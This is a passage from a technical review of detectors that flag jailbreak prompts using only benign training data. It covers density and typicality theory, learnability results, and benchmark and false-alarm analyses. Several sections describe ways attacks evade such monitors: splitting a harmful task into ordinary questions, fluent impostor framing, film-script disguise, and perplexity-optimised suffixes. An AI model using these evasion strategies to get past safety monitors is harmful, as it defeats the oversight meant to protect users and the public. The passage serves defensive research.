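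Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain the direction of the effect by the simplicity of the outliers. They use a model with two distant clusters in three dimensions. The main cluster is a thin sheet, wide in two directions, and the outlier cluster is a thin thread, long in only one. If the sheet's width and the thread's length are 1, both are 0.0001 thick, and the thread holds one thousandth of the probability, then the density at the centre of the thread is about ten times that at the centre of the sheet, because the thread's volume is far smaller. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if its likelihood is high and the model's distribution around it also extends in enough directions.

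Jailbreaks made from a template might be simple in this sense, since they share most of their wording and may vary less than ordinary requests. If their activations also lay near the middle of the benign ones, a density-based detector would assign them especially high likelihoods and accept them. Image experiments can't show whether this happens in a language model.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) responded to the paradox by testing for typicality directly, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They estimate *H* by averaging the surprise of the training images, then flag a batch of new images if its average surprise is too far from *H* in either direction. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of the same size from held-out benign images and measure how much the average varies by chance.

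The test works well on large batches and unevenly on small ones. With the model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, it flagged every batch of ten house-number images but only 42% of pairs, with about 1% false alarms. With Glow trained on clothing photographs, it flagged 14% of pairs of handwritten digits. A jailbreak detector normally has to judge one prompt at a time, so it can't average over a batch.

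Larger batches don't always help. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained a different model, PixelCNN, on images of clothing and tested it on images of letters, the likelihoods of the two almost coincided, and the test flagged only 1% of batches even with 25 images in each. The test isn't guaranteed to work when the outliers' typical set lies inside the model's own, and an attacker who wants to pass as benign is trying to create that situation.

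### A change of coordinates can turn an inlier into an outlier

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a flawless density model would not be enough, because density depends on how we choose to describe the data.

If an invertible function *f* changes the coordinates, the density at the new point is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *f* and its determinant measures how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it. No information is lost, since *f* can be undone, and the request behind the data point is as harmful or harmless as before.

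The logarithm example earlier showed a change of coordinates turning one inlier into an outlier. Le Lan and Dinh show that such changes can alter densities almost without limit. Under mild conditions, one can replace each coordinate with its percentile given the coordinates before it. The data then fill a cube evenly and every point has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out any point. One can also choose nearly any ranking of the points in advance and make their densities follow it by changing only one coordinate.

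Their most surprising result can be shown with the earlier two-dimensional Gaussian, whose detector flags (4, 0) and accepts (2, 2). A continuous, invertible map can swap these two points while the data as a whole still follow exactly the same Gaussian. Roughly, the map turns the distribution into a uniform one, rotates a small region containing both points by half a turn, and then undoes the first step. A detector fitted after the swap would draw the same disc as before, but the request it used to flag would now fall inside the disc and be accepted, and the other would be flagged. So learning the distribution perfectly, even one as simple as a Gaussian, doesn't determine which inputs are anomalies.

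Defenders don't build detectors on coordinates chosen to make them fail, and they can fairly object that a language model's layers aren't arbitrary, because training has arranged them so that related texts tend to be near each other. Le Lan and Dinh accept that a representation can be a useful source of prior knowledge, but complain that people rarely state or justify that knowledge. The objection does save the detector, but it makes the detector rely on the claim that the chosen layer and scaling put jailbreaks where benign inputs are sparse. No amount of benign data can confirm that claim.

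The Neyman–Pearson ratio of attack density to benign density stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates, because the same stretching factor divides both densities and cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios for this reason, but note that using one requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

### When outliers are learnable at all

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 work, gives a theory of when training on benign data alone can succeed. The learner is trained only on samples from a benign distribution, then tested on a mixture of benign inputs and outliers. Detection is defined as learnable if a single algorithm, given enough benign samples, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every combination of benign and outlier distributions under consideration.

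Detection isn't learnable if the benign and attack distributions may overlap freely. Suppose a question makes up 1% of benign requests. It might also make up half of all attacks, or attackers might never ask it. If attacks are as common as benign requests, the best rule flags the question in the first case and accepts it in the second. The benign training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which rule to use.

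Ruling out overlap is still not enough in general, because attacks could lie arbitrarily close to benign inputs, in the gaps between them, and a finite sample can't show where those gaps are. Fang and colleagues prove this result for detectors of limited complexity, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend it to detectors of any complexity. They also relax the goal by letting the required number of samples depend on the distribution.

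Fang and colleagues find an exception when the set of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of bounded length form a finite set, but a very large one. Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. For one-class detection, the theorem also requires a detector that can represent practically any division of the inputs into benign and harmful. A list of approved prompts would meet this requirement, but it would classify prompts correctly only once it included nearly everything that benign users write.

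More useful guarantees require some separation between the classes. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is learnable if every outlier is more than a fixed distance τ from every benign input. Their procedure here amounts to accepting everything within τ of a training sample, which is the nearest-neighbour detector with *k* = 1. It never accepts an outlier, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as the sample grows. Detection is also learnable if the two classes don't overlap and the density of one of them is sufficiently smooth.

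Even when learning is possible, it can be impractically slow, as it can for minimum-volume sets. If the benign region is a ball of radius 5τ, covering it takes at least 5^d balls of radius τ, where *d* is the number of dimensions. In 20 dimensions, that is about 95 trillion balls.

Fang and colleagues give a condition that is more directly useful for designing a detector. It applies when inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible benign distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each benign distribution, a single rule is nearly the best both at accepting it and at rejecting every outlier distribution that might come with it. For jailbreaks, a single accepted region would have to suit ordinary users and exclude every kind of attack.

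Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice than the theory implies because real datasets have convenient properties and the test cases may be average. This explanation seems right for published collections of jailbreaks, but it is less reassuring when an attacker is looking for the worst case.

### What follows for the choice of activation features

Choosing a layer, token position, directions and scaling amounts to guessing where attacks lie. A good guess, as described by the learnability results, would produce features in which attacks lie some distance from benign inputs.

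Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use image classifiers to show two ways features can fall short. First, the features may not contain the relevant distinction. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used a Mahalanobis detector on its features to spot dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Language models trained to refuse harmful requests are probably less prone to this problem, since that training encourages them to represent harmfulness.

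The other problem, irrelevant features, looks more serious for activations. When Li and colleagues let the Mahalanobis detector use only the directions that worked best for a known set of outliers, its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of outliers made detection worse on others. An activation reflects topic, language, length and format as well as harm, and benign examples alone don't show which of these should count. In the 1,024-dimensional example, the detector would easily catch the point if someone knew which coordinate had moved to 10 and kept only that one and 31 others. The point would then be at a distance of about 11.5, against a threshold of 7.3.

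Better modelling of benign activations can make detection worse. Li and colleagues give an example with benign inputs centred on 0 and outliers centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true benign model scores each point by its distance from 0 and gets an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the benign data badly but gets 0.92, because it scores points as more unusual the further right they are, and the outliers tend to be on the right. With real image features, detection steadily improved as an accurate covariance matrix was replaced step by step with one that has equal variance in every direction.

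So a good fit to benign data doesn't reliably show which layer or directions to use. Designers can at least test for distances that are too small, keep the number of dimensions low, and check that their results hold when the layer or scaling changes. They need harmful examples to identify directions related to harm, but a benign-only detector is trained without any.

### Are jailbreaks out of distribution by definition?

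Ganguly and colleagues hold that adversarial prompts are out of distribution by definition, which would make it unnecessary to ask where attacks lie. If "in distribution" just means "safe", their claim is true, but it doesn't show whether a detector could measure the difference. If they mean that every adversarial prompt lands where safe prompts are rare, the claim is factual and could be false.

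Attackers and ordinary users no doubt produce different distributions of prompts, but two distributions can differ while many of their samples look alike, as in the example centred on 0 and 2. Ganguly and colleagues prove that their neighbour statistics have different expected values when the distributions differ in certain ways. A difference in averages doesn't mean that every attack is unusual, and a detector has to decide whether to refuse each request.

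The claim fits an attack that adds a garbled suffix to a harmful request, and the activations may well be as atypical as the text. But the harm comes from the request, not the suffix. A request for a cake recipe with the same suffix would be just as garbled but harmless, and the original request would still be harmful without it. A detector that catches such attacks may have learned to detect garbling, in which case it will also flag corrupted log files.

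A question about an unfamiliar specialty can be atypical but harmless. For example, a question in Welsh about repairing medieval parchment may be far from every request in the training data. Such questions are consistent with the premise that jailbreaks are atypical, since it doesn't imply that all atypical requests are jailbreaks, but they make a low false-positive rate harder to achieve. Ganguly and colleagues include off-topic queries in the "harmful" distribution they want to detect, which is reasonable for a bank's customer-service bot, but a general assistant has no off-topic queries.

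Conversely, splitting a harmful task into ordinary questions lets an attacker do harm without unusual inputs. Suppose each question is one that a chemistry student might ask word for word, and the attacker asks each in a fresh conversation. The same model given the same text computes the same activations, so a detector must give the student and the attacker the same score. This is the overlap that makes outlier detection unlearnable, and using a better layer or more data can't remove it. Averaging over a batch, as in the typicality test, wouldn't help either, because a set of ordinary questions has an ordinary average surprise. Only a method that examines how the questions fit together could detect the harm. If "adversarial prompts" includes these questions, the claim that all such prompts are out of distribution is false.

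A fluent, persuasive request need not deviate from natural language. An example is a polite letter from someone who says they are a toxicologist and explains why they need an answer. Polite explanations and job titles are common in benign requests, and real toxicologists write letters like this. The subject may be rare, but that is weak evidence of harm. Suppose one in 10,000 benign requests is about poisons, one in 100 attacks is, and one in 100,000 of all requests is an attack. A detector that flags every request about poisons will then raise about 1,000 false alarms for each attack it catches.

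The model's activations might still distinguish the impostor's letter from a genuine one, if they represent the writer's intent as well as the wording and subject. The premise would then hold for fluent attacks, as a fact about how that particular model processes them. If the activations don't represent intent, the toxicologist and the impostor will be in the same part of the benign distribution, and a detector fitted to that distribution will have to accept both or flag both.

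## Benign-only detectors tested on fixed attacks

Researchers have reported nearly perfect scores for several detectors that learn mostly or entirely from harmless inputs. These scores show that the detectors can tell one set of harmless inputs from one set of attacks. But the two sets usually come from different datasets, which also differ in topic and format, so the detectors may be responding to those differences rather than to harm.

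### Perplexity filters

The earliest benign-only jailbreak detectors, from 2023, read the text of a prompt instead of the activations. They need no special training, because a language model has already learned what ordinary text looks like. It gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the log perplexity of a prompt is the average surprise over its *n* tokens:

log PPL(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

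The filter flags a prompt if this number reaches a threshold. The model's training text includes harmful material but little gibberish, so the filter is suited to detecting attacks that add a string of machine-optimised nonsense to a request.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested two versions on five small open models. One averages the surprise of tokens over the whole prompt, and the other averages it over short windows. Windows help because ordinary text can lower the whole-prompt average when only part of the prompt is gibberish. If 80 ordinary tokens average a surprise of 3 and 20 gibberish tokens average 10, the whole prompt averages only 4.4, but a 10-token window inside the gibberish averages 10.

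The same work also tested an adaptive attacker, who optimised the added text for low perplexity as well as for a harmful answer. Putting too much weight on perplexity made the attack ineffective. At the highest weight that still worked, almost every attack passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. This is some evidence for the third premise, that attackers can't look normal and still get their answer. But it applies to one kind of automated search, and a person can write a fluent jailbreak without an optimiser.

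*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a related setting, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter can also flag code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity.

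### JailDAM: resemblance to a list of harms

To catch fluent attacks, later detectors use representations of meaning. The results below for these detectors all come from fixed attacks.

JailDAM protects models that accept images as well as text, where an attacker can put a harmful instruction in a picture. It doesn't read the guarded model's activations. Instead, Nian and colleagues use CLIP, a separate network that represents text and images as vectors. They stored the CLIP vectors of GPT-4o's list of harmful concepts, such as "phishing attempts" and "tracking pixels", as the rows of a matrix *P*. For an input with CLIP vector E(x) of dimension *d*, they compute

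Z = softmax(E(x)·Pᵀ / √d)

once for the text and once for the image. An autoencoder learns to rebuild these numbers for safe inputs, and its reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

The softmax function makes the entries of *Z* positive and scales them to add up to 1. If an input becomes more similar to every concept by the same amount, *Z* stays the same. The autoencoder therefore receives information about which harms an input resembles most, but not about how strongly it resembles harm overall.

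JailDAM is not strictly benign-only because it uses a list of harms, but it can guard a model whose internals are inaccessible. After deployment, when an input resembles none of the stored concepts, JailDAM overwrites the least-used concept with whatever the existing ones fail to capture about the input. Nian and colleagues intend these updates to keep the list current as new attacks appear, but the updates also let one user's inputs affect the scores of later users.

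### Simple distances on LLaVA's activations

Hua and colleagues repeated JailDAM's test with two much simpler detectors, one using the Mahalanobis distance and the other using the distance to the third-nearest neighbour. They fitted both to activations from layer 16 of LLaVA, an open model that accepts images. The 414 training inputs came from MM-Vet-v2, a set of questions about images that tests a model's general abilities. The attacks came from three published collections, one of which contains harmful instructions as pictures of text.

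The Mahalanobis detector, a standard formula fitted to a few hundred harmless inputs, had an overall AUROC of 0.994, and the nearest-neighbour detector had 0.964. The purpose-built systems scored lower. JailDAM had 0.955, while GradSafe and HiddenDetect, two earlier methods that look for safety signals inside the model, had 0.851 and 0.805.

The harmless test inputs were the remaining fifth of MM-Vet-v2, or about 100 questions. One false alarm among them is a false-positive rate of about 1%, so the test can't show whether either detector would work at 0.05%, the flag rate of Anthropic's production system.

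MANATEE, from February 2026, fits a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to benign activations. In principle, such a model can represent clusters and gaps that a single ellipsoid would lump together.

### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues fitted the detector Trust The Typical only to safe texts. It evaluates a prompt using four statistics about the prompt's neighbours in each text encoder's embedding space.

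Two of the statistics depend only on the new prompt and the safe reference prompts. Both use a ball around each reference prompt, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. "Precision" measures whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and "density" measures how many it falls inside.

The other two use a ball around the new prompt that reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbour among *the other prompts being tested*. "Recall" is the share of reference prompts inside that ball, and "coverage" records whether there are any. A prompt's score therefore depends on what else is in the test batch. If the batch contains hundreds of similar attacks, each attack has close neighbours, so its ball is small and probably contains no safe reference prompts. A single attack among ordinary requests would need a much larger ball to reach *k* neighbours,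 which could easily contain safe reference prompts and make the attack look more normal.

These batch statistics account for much of the detector's performance. When Ganguly and colleagues removed them, the main error measure rose from less than 2% to between 21% and 35% on four benchmarks. A test with a few attacks scattered through a large stream of benign requests would measure how much of this benefit remains in deployment.

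The FPR@95 figures that Ganguly and colleagues report don't match their definition of the measure. They define it as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their numbers fit the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. In a test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, they report 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but doesn't match any whole number out of 250. In another, with 600 harmful prompts and 1,500 safe ones, they report 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600 but doesn't match any whole number out of 1,500.

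At a 5% false-positive rate, the share of harmful prompts the detector misses varies widely by dataset. Its two versions miss 16% and 17% of the prompts in AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests, 59% and 67% of those in HarmBench, and 81% and 88% of those in XSTest, where many unsafe questions are worded much like safe ones. The AUROC on XSTest is only 0.58 for one version and 0.68 for the other.

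The 46 harmful prompts mentioned above are a better test of the premise that jailbreaks are atypical. They come from HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. The detector caught 44 of them at a 5% false-positive rate, with an AUROC of 0.98. Ganguly and colleagues suspect that these prompts express harmful intent in an unusual way. The detector may instead have picked up the style of the rewriting, since all 46 prompts came from the same method and all the safe ones came from a single general dataset, Dolly. Adding sincere questions from chemistry students to the safe prompts would help separate the two explanations.

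Ganguly and colleagues also tried the plain Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings, and it often ranked prompts the wrong way round. The AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench, so a random harmful prompt looked less unusual than a random safe one 73% of the time. On another collection of plainly harmful requests, it was 0.22. The same formula scored 0.994 in Hua and colleagues' test, which used different features and different benign data. Their benign data came from a single narrow benchmark, from which almost anything else would stand out, while Ganguly and colleagues used a broad mix of instructions. Short, simply worded harmful requests may well lie near the middle of such a mix.

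### FrameShield and the wording around a request

Some jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and change only its presentation, for example by asking for a scene in a film script. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) call this presentation the framing in *Hiding in Plain Text*. They trained a small network to split an activation into a goal vector and a framing vector, using pairs of prompts that share a goal or a framing. Their detector, FrameShield, flags unusual framing vectors.

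They fit its outlier model to about 1,200 benign prompts. First they rescale the framing vector so that benign prompts vary equally in every direction. Then they discard the directions that originally accounted for 80% of the benign variation. If *z* is the rescaled vector and *P* holds the discarded directions, the anomaly score is the squared length of what remains:

s(x) = ‖z − PPᵀz‖²

The score is a squared Mahalanobis distance that ignores the directions in which benign prompts vary most. If benign framing vectors are roughly Gaussian, it follows a chi-squared distribution. Farzam and colleagues use this to justify a threshold at the 95th percentile, which should flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

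The accuracy figures suggest that the real false-positive rate was sometimes far higher. On Llama-2-7B, the version that reads the last layer had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 score of 0.70. The F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + errors), where TP is the share of test prompts that are correctly flagged attacks. Errors made up 42% of the test prompts, so TP must be about 49%, which leaves 9% as correctly accepted harmless prompts. If half the test prompts were harmless, the detector flagged about four in five of those. Setting the threshold from the scores of held-out benign prompts, as conformal prediction does, would have avoided the Gaussian assumption.

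A second version chooses its layer by comparing benign prompts with harmful ones. It raised accuracy on Llama-2-7B to 0.80 and reached 0.94 on Qwen2.5-7B, but it did worse than the first version on two of the eight models tested.

Neither version of FrameShield is benign-only, because the network that produces the framing vectors also learned from harmful prompts. Farzam and colleagues built their training pairs by having GPT-4.1 vary a set of known jailbreaks, and they tested FrameShield on prompts from the same collection. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how well it detects attacks with unfamiliar framings.

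### What harmful examples add

The attack-free detector introduced earlier gives a direct comparison between features chosen with and without harmful examples. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, train a linear classifier at each layer on 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful inputs. For an activation *h*, the classifier at layer *ℓ* estimates the probability that the input is unsafe:

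C_ℓ(h) = sigmoid(w_ℓ·h + b_ℓ)

They keep the layers where this works at least 90% of the time on validation data. An autoencoder then learns from 320 safe inputs the usual pattern of these probabilities across layers. Its input is a few dozen numbers instead of the thousands in each layer's activation.

The full method's average AUROC over six attacks was between 0.97 and 0.98 on three models. Liang and colleagues then made the detector benign-only by removing the classifiers and giving the autoencoder the raw activations from all layers. This hurt performance more than any other change they tried. Replacing the classifiers with features from HiddenDetect recovered only part of the loss, with an AUROC of 0.811 on one model, compared with 0.982 for the full method. Training the classifiers on harmful examples evidently gave the autoencoder more useful directions in activation space.

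On average, the classifiers gave safe inputs the lowest probability of being unsafe, jailbreaks a higher one, and bare harmful requests the highest. This supports the idea that an attack can get past a model's refusal training and still leave traces in its intermediate layers. But the ranges of these probabilities overlapped considerably at individual layers, so Liang and colleagues needed the autoencoder to combine the results across layers.

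Even this method does much worse at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 49%, 76% and 72% of attacks on the three models. It caught no attacks from MML, which hides a request by encrypting it across the text and image, although the AUROC for MML on LLaVA was 0.96. A looser threshold, set to flag about 10% of safe inputs, gave an F1 score of 0.955 for the same attack and model.

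*Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trains on harmless and plainly harmful prompts but no jailbreaks. It uses two sets of numbers that the fourth layer computes and then multiplies together, taken just before the multiplication, and gives less weight to tokens that look unlike ordinary text. Average accuracy on unseen jailbreaks was 96% on Llama-3-8B, 94% on Mistral-7B and 90% on Vicuna-7B. Without these features and weights, accuracy on one attack, AutoDAN, fell from 98% to 49%, which is about chance, so training on harmful examples was not enough by itself.

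Lin and colleagues kept jailbreaks out of the training data but used them when designing the detector. They used AutoDAN prompts to find the layers where harmless, harmful and jailbreak inputs differed most, and AutoDAN was also one of their three test attacks.

### Do the scores reflect harm or differences between datasets?

A detector can score well without responding to harm if the harmless and harmful test inputs differ in other ways. The table lists what some of the tests compared.

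| Detector | Harmless test inputs | Harmful test inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, LLaVA activations | MM-Vet-v2 | Three attack collections | 0.994 |
| Mahalanobis, FLAVA embeddings | MM-Vet-v2 | Three attack collections | 0.977 |
| Learning to Detect | MM-Vet-v2 | Six attacks, mostly on MM-SafetyBench questions | 0.971–0.984 |
| Trust The Typical | General instructions | AdvBench | 0.958–0.968 |
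| Trust The Typical | OR-Bench, safe prompts | OR-Bench, toxic prompts | 0.911–0.934 |
| Trust The Typical | General instructions | XSTest | 0.580–0.679 |
| Trust The Typical | hh-rlhf, preferred replies | hh-rlhf, rejected replies | About 0.5 |

The scores tend to fall as the two sides become more alike. The last row, hh-rlhf, is an extreme case, since its preferred and rejected replies may differ by only a word and the preferred ones can contain profanity. Ganguly and colleagues found that no method they tried did much better than chance on it. The OR-Bench result is more encouraging. Both sides come from that benchmark, and the safe prompts are ones that models sometimes refuse by mistake, yet the detector, trained on other safe OR-Bench prompts, caught about three quarters of the toxic prompts at a 5% false-positive rate.

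Much of the 0.977 probably came from the difference between MM-Vet-v2 and everything else, and the second row is the clearest sign of this. FLAVA is a general-purpose network for text and images, and its embeddings contain nothing about how LLaVA processes a prompt. Yet a Mahalanobis detector fitted to them scored only 0.017 below the one that used LLaVA's activations. FLAVA may represent harmful topics, so its success doesn't prove that harm was irrelevant. But on a harder benchmark, which drew both its benign and its malicious inputs from several sources, the best classifier that Hua and colleagues trained on FLAVA embeddings scored only 0.617, even though its training data included malicious examples.

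Some of the claims for Trust The Typical have the same weakness. A version trained on OpenAssistant prompts scored between 0.95 and 0.98 on toxic prompts in 14 languages, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that harm looks similar in every language. But the safe prompts came from OpenAssistant in each case. Without harmless Japanese prompts to compare with the toxic Japanese ones, the test can't show whether the detector responds to harm or to an unfamiliar language. Likewise, the score of 0.996 on harmful coding requests was measured against general instructions, not harmless coding requests.

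Harmful training examples can introduce the same problem. Liang and colleagues took their safe training questions from a dataset of questions about images, such as whether a vehicle is tall, and their harmful ones from AdvBench. A classifier could separate these by topic or sentence form. Their classifier already worked well by the fourth layer. They suggest that visual information helps the model recognise harm early, but the classifier may equally have been detecting differences between the datasets.

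A good control would vary harm and presentation separately. It needs four groups of prompts: harmless and harmful requests, each written both in ordinary wording and in the form a jailbreak uses. Most of the tests above compare ordinary harmless requests with disguised harmful ones, so harm and presentation change together. Comparing disguised harmless requests with disguised harmful ones would isolate harm. If a detector scores about 0.5 on that comparison but easily separates disguised harmless requests from ordinary ones, it has learned to recognise the disguise.

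Parts of this control already exist. Hua and colleagues chose layers for their later detectors using SGXSTest, which pairs nearly identical harmless and malicious prompts, such as a question about sniping the best deals on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there. They found that the middle layers separated the two kinds best, which suggests that LLaVA's activations contain information about harm. They didn't report how well their benign-only detectors rank the same pairs. Farzam and colleagues' collection varies goals and framings separately, so it could supply the disguised prompts if enough of the alternative goals were harmless.

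The labels would have to reflect harm rather than presentation. When Ganguly and colleagues tested their detector on WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, they counted a prompt as harmful if it was harmful or adversarial in form. Flagging a harmless request written like a jailbreak therefore improved the score. A detector that does well on such a test could still block a novelist's request for help with a film script and miss a harmful request made in ordinary words.

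## False alarms on unfamiliar benign requests

Users keep asking about new things, so a benign-only detector has to accept harmless requests that differ from those in its training data. Most of the tests described so far could not measure this, because their harmless prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. When researchers added harmless prompts from other sources, false alarms rose sharply.

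### Why a new topic looks like an attack

Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM's autoencoder on MM-Vet's general image questions and tested it twice. The first test followed JailDAM's original design, with held-out MM-Vet questions as the harmless inputs and attacks from MM-SafetyBench. The second test used the same trained model but added questions about medical images and text-only instructions, two kinds of harmless input absent from its training data.

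| Measure | Familiar harmless inputs only | With unfamiliar harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Precision (share of flagged inputs that are attacks) | 0.949 | 0.569 |
| Recall (share of attacks flagged) | 0.976 | 0.945 |

Recall barely changed, so the detector still caught the attacks, but it flagged many more harmless inputs. The figures imply about 5 false alarms for every 100 attacks in the first test and about 72 in the second. Some of that increase was inevitable because the second test had more harmless inputs. But AUROC doesn't depend on the number of harmless inputs, so its fall shows that the new ones looked more suspicious to the detector than the old ones.

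The medical questions caused most of the false alarms. Their reconstruction error averaged 0.166, compared with 0.158 for the attacks and 0.099 for the familiar questions. The errors for medical questions and attacks overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate the two. The text-only instructions had low errors, which shows that unfamiliar inputs don't always raise false alarms. JailDAM uses CLIP vectors instead of activations, but any detector trained only on harmless inputs can fail for the same reason.

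Suppose a share π of requests are attacks, with density *g*, and the rest are harmless, with density *f*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a request *x* is an attack is

π·g(x) / (π·g(x) + (1 − π)·f(x))

A benign-only detector has no estimate of *g*, and its estimate of *f* is imperfect because it estimates the density of its training data, not of the harmless requests the service receives. The training density could be close to zero for both a question about an X-ray and a jailbreak, in which case the detector gives them the same score and has to flag both or neither. But in a hospital, *f* is high for the X-ray question and *g* is tiny, so the question is almost certainly harmless, while the reverse is true for the jailbreak. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of image classifiers, whose features can show how far an input is from the training data, when the defender wants to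 know whether it came from a different source.

The defender can add medical questions to the training data, but only after realising that users will ask them. Nian and colleagues object to collecting unsafe inputs because the set can never be comprehensive. The same objection applies to safe inputs, although a service's own traffic provides a steady supply of them.

Some published false-positive rates are much lower, but they are weak evidence about unfamiliar requests. Ganguly and colleagues took most of their safe test prompts from a held-out part of the corpus they trained on. Their detector's AUROC levelled off at about 0.9 with 1,000 training prompts, which they present as a sign of efficiency. A thousand prompts can't cover everything people ask a general assistant, so the test may mostly have required the detector to recognise the style of that corpus.

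Zhang and colleagues report that their detector flagged only 2% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from OR-Bench, at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. But according to Tehabsim and colleagues, 200 of the detector's 800 benign reference prompts also come from OR-Bench, so the test prompts were a familiar type.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured such false alarms in four detectors that read a language model's internals, and in a perplexity filter. They ran the tests on four open models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. The four detectors were GradSafe, HiddenDetect, a linear probe and Zhang and colleagues' detector, which follows a prompt's neighbours from layer to layer and flags trajectories unlike those of benign prompts.

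Each detector's threshold was set on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and was intended to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage each detector flagged of 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users of a chatbot.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory detector | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
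| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |

HiddenDetect stayed closest to the target, but it caught only 3.7% of attacks on Mistral. Results were similar on WildChat, the other collection of real conversations, where 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model, counting the perplexity filter, had false-alarm rates above 5%.

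Chance explains little of this. With only 200 calibration prompts, an unlucky draw could push the true false-positive rate to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that. Setting the trajectory detector's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat gave a lower false-positive rate than setting it on Dolly. Unlabelled attacks among the WildChat prompts don't seem to explain it either, since removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little.

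At least for the trajectory detector and the probe, the false alarms arise partly because both use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Dolly prompts therefore score unusually low, and a threshold that only 5% of them exceed is too low for other benign prompts. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover those prompts, because it applies only to new prompts that are exchangeable with the calibration prompts.

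An operator can correct the false-positive rate by calibrating on real users' prompts, but the detector then catches fewer attacks. The trajectory detector's average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. With a 1% false-positive target, the trajectory detector caught between 12.5% and 36.9% of attacks, depending on the model. The highest rate among the four detectors at that target was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3.

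Detection rates vary widely between the attack families in these averages. SAA attacks add a machine-optimised suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-2, the trajectory detector caught 11.4% of them when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%. If an operator holds the false-positive rate at 5%, a small change in users' habits could therefore determine whether the detector catches nearly all of a family or very little of it.

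The trajectory detector also relies on malicious reference prompts, but the errors in its threshold come from differences between two sets of harmless prompts. A detector with no malicious examples has no obvious protection against such errors.

### When one request in a thousand is an attack

Suppose a service receives a million requests, including 1,000 attacks spread evenly over the twelve families. The table applies the trajectory detector's measured rates on Llama-2 to this traffic.

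| Threshold | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% target, set on Dolly | 23.6% | 965 | 235,764 | 0.4% |
| 5% target, set on ToxicChat | 5.4% | 570 | 53,946 | 1.0% |
| 1% target, set on ToxicChat | 1.4% | 125 | 13,986 | 0.9% |

Even with the better 5% threshold, 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Moving to the 1% target removes about 40,000 false alarms, but an alarm is no more likely to be correct, because the detection rate falls by at least as large a proportion as the false-positive rate. The difference in the share of correct alarms, 1.0% versus 0.9%, may be chance, since the 1.4% rate comes from only 7 of 500 prompts.

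For a given rate of attacks, the share of alarms that are correct depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools for predicting violent crime, calculates the ratio needed for half of all alarms to be correct. If 1% of cases are positive, the ratio must be at least 99. If 0.1% are, the same formula gives 999. The trajectory detector in the second row has a ratio of about 10.6. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate cannot exceed 20, even if it catches every attack, so at most 2% of its alarms would be correct if 0.1% of inputs were attacks.

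A false-positive rate of 0.1% would be almost low enough. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example from fraud prevention in which a defence passes 99.9% of harmless cases and stops 90% of attacks. With one attack per thousand cases, 47.4% of its interventions are justified. The paper recommends measuring false alarms on a service's own traffic, but this is hard at such a low rate because two tests of 500 harmless prompts each would produce only one false alarm on average.

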